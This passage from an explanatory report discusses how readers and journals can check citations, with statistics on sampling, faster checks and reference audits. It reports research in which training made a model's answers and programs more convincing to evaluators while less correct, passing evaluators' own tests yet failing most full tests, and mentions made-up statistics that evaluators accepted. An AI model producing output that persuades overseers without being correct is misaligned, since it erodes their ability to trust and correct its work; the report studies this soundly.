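The formula assumes an unlimited number of citations. If a report has 113 and a reader checks 20 and finds them all sound, the reader can be 95% confident that no more than 14 of the 113, or about 12%, are faulty. Ruling out faults altogether takes far more checking. If only one citation were faulty, a reader would have to check 108 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

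Checking a small sample of citations is a much better way to expose a bad report than to certify a good one. In the best result from the audit by Onweller and colleagues, 77% of citations supported their claims. At that rate, five random checks would find at least one fault 73% of the time, and 20 checks would do so more than 99% of the time. A reader who finds one fault in 20 checks can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 22%.

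These bounds assume that the reader recognises every fault. If the reader recognises only a share c of them, the bound must be divided by c. On the story questions with the first reward, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, so c fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. At those rates, a reader who found no fault in 20 citations could conclude that the fault rate was at most about 24% before training and 40% afterwards. These figures are only an illustration, because comparing a claim with a cited page is a different task, but they show how persuasive writing can make the same amount of checking less informative.

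A reader who checks only the first few citations can't judge the whole report from them. Even a random sample can miss the one citation on which the main conclusion depends, so it makes sense to check the most important claims separately and use the sample to estimate the reliability of the rest.

### Features that make a check faster

Several features of a text reduce the work of a check, though each leaves something for the reader to do:

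| Feature | Work it saves | What the reader still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage | Finding the relevant words | That the quotation is real, in context and supports the claim |
| Page or section number | Searching a long document | That the passage supports the claim |
| One claim per citation | Working out what the source is meant to support | That it supports that claim |
| Shared data and code | Rebuilding the analysis | That the code matches the description and the data are sound |

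If including a quotation and page number with each citation cut the average check from three minutes to one, a reader could check 60 citations in an hour instead of 20. Finding no faults in 60 citations would put an upper limit of about 5% on the fault rate, compared with about 14% for 20 citations.

However, readers don't always use the means of checking that a text gives them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage, yet at least one accepted the made-up statistics about open-access publishing. They had three minutes, which is little time to search 5,000 tokens for a figure that isn't there. Software can do this search instantly, so quotations are more useful when it has already matched them to the source. Most of the current models tested in *Verifiable by Construction* could supply quotations that passed such a check.

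The programming task gives some evidence that being able to run shared code helps readers less if they try only the cases its author is likely to have handled. Evaluators ran the programs, but their few simple tests missed errors that the full set, averaging 34 tests per problem, would have found. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one.

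Shared code also made it possible to discover that the stories had been shortened, which the published paper didn't mention. Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment and became suspicious when their models kept giving the same letter. They could find the lines that cut the stories just by reading the code, but each corrected training run took eight high-end processors about three days, which few readers could afford. According to a comment on the LessWrong version, later papers had cited the experiment as an example of a natural training set-up, so the researchers who wrote them had apparently not noticed the problem.

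Readers can also protect themselves by working out their own answer before reading the explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this on ten automated judges. Answering the question first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, compared with only reading the explanation before judging. Telling them to judge conservatively increased it by 25%, though the effects varied between judges. People might respond differently, and answering first works only for questions they can answer.

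### Reference checks before publication

A journal or conference can check a reference once for all its readers, which takes much less work than having each reader check it. Zhao and colleagues found that existing checks missed many fabrications, both in arXiv's moderation and at journals that published bioRxiv preprints.

Automatic lookups take little effort but raise many false alarms. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, 1.54% of references had no database match even after cleaning. If such references were spread randomly across papers, about 46% of papers with 40 references would have at least one. Most of the flagged references would be real, because in most archives far fewer than 1.54% of references are fabricated. A venue that automatically rejected papers with unmatched references would punish many honest authors, so an editor or the author has to check each flagged reference.

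Stricter filters, like those in the *Lancet* audit, reduce that work but miss more fabrications. To test whether real sources support the claims, a venue could pick 20 citations at random from each paper and ask the authors for the passage that supports each claim. Checking them would take an editor about an hour per paper at three minutes each, or 20 minutes if having the passages cut each check to one minute.

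Errors that survive these checks need a way to be corrected after publication. OpenAI released its October results with protocols for revising papers and handling citations, which drew on advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study. It also promised to improve the citations and mathematical exposition in future releases.
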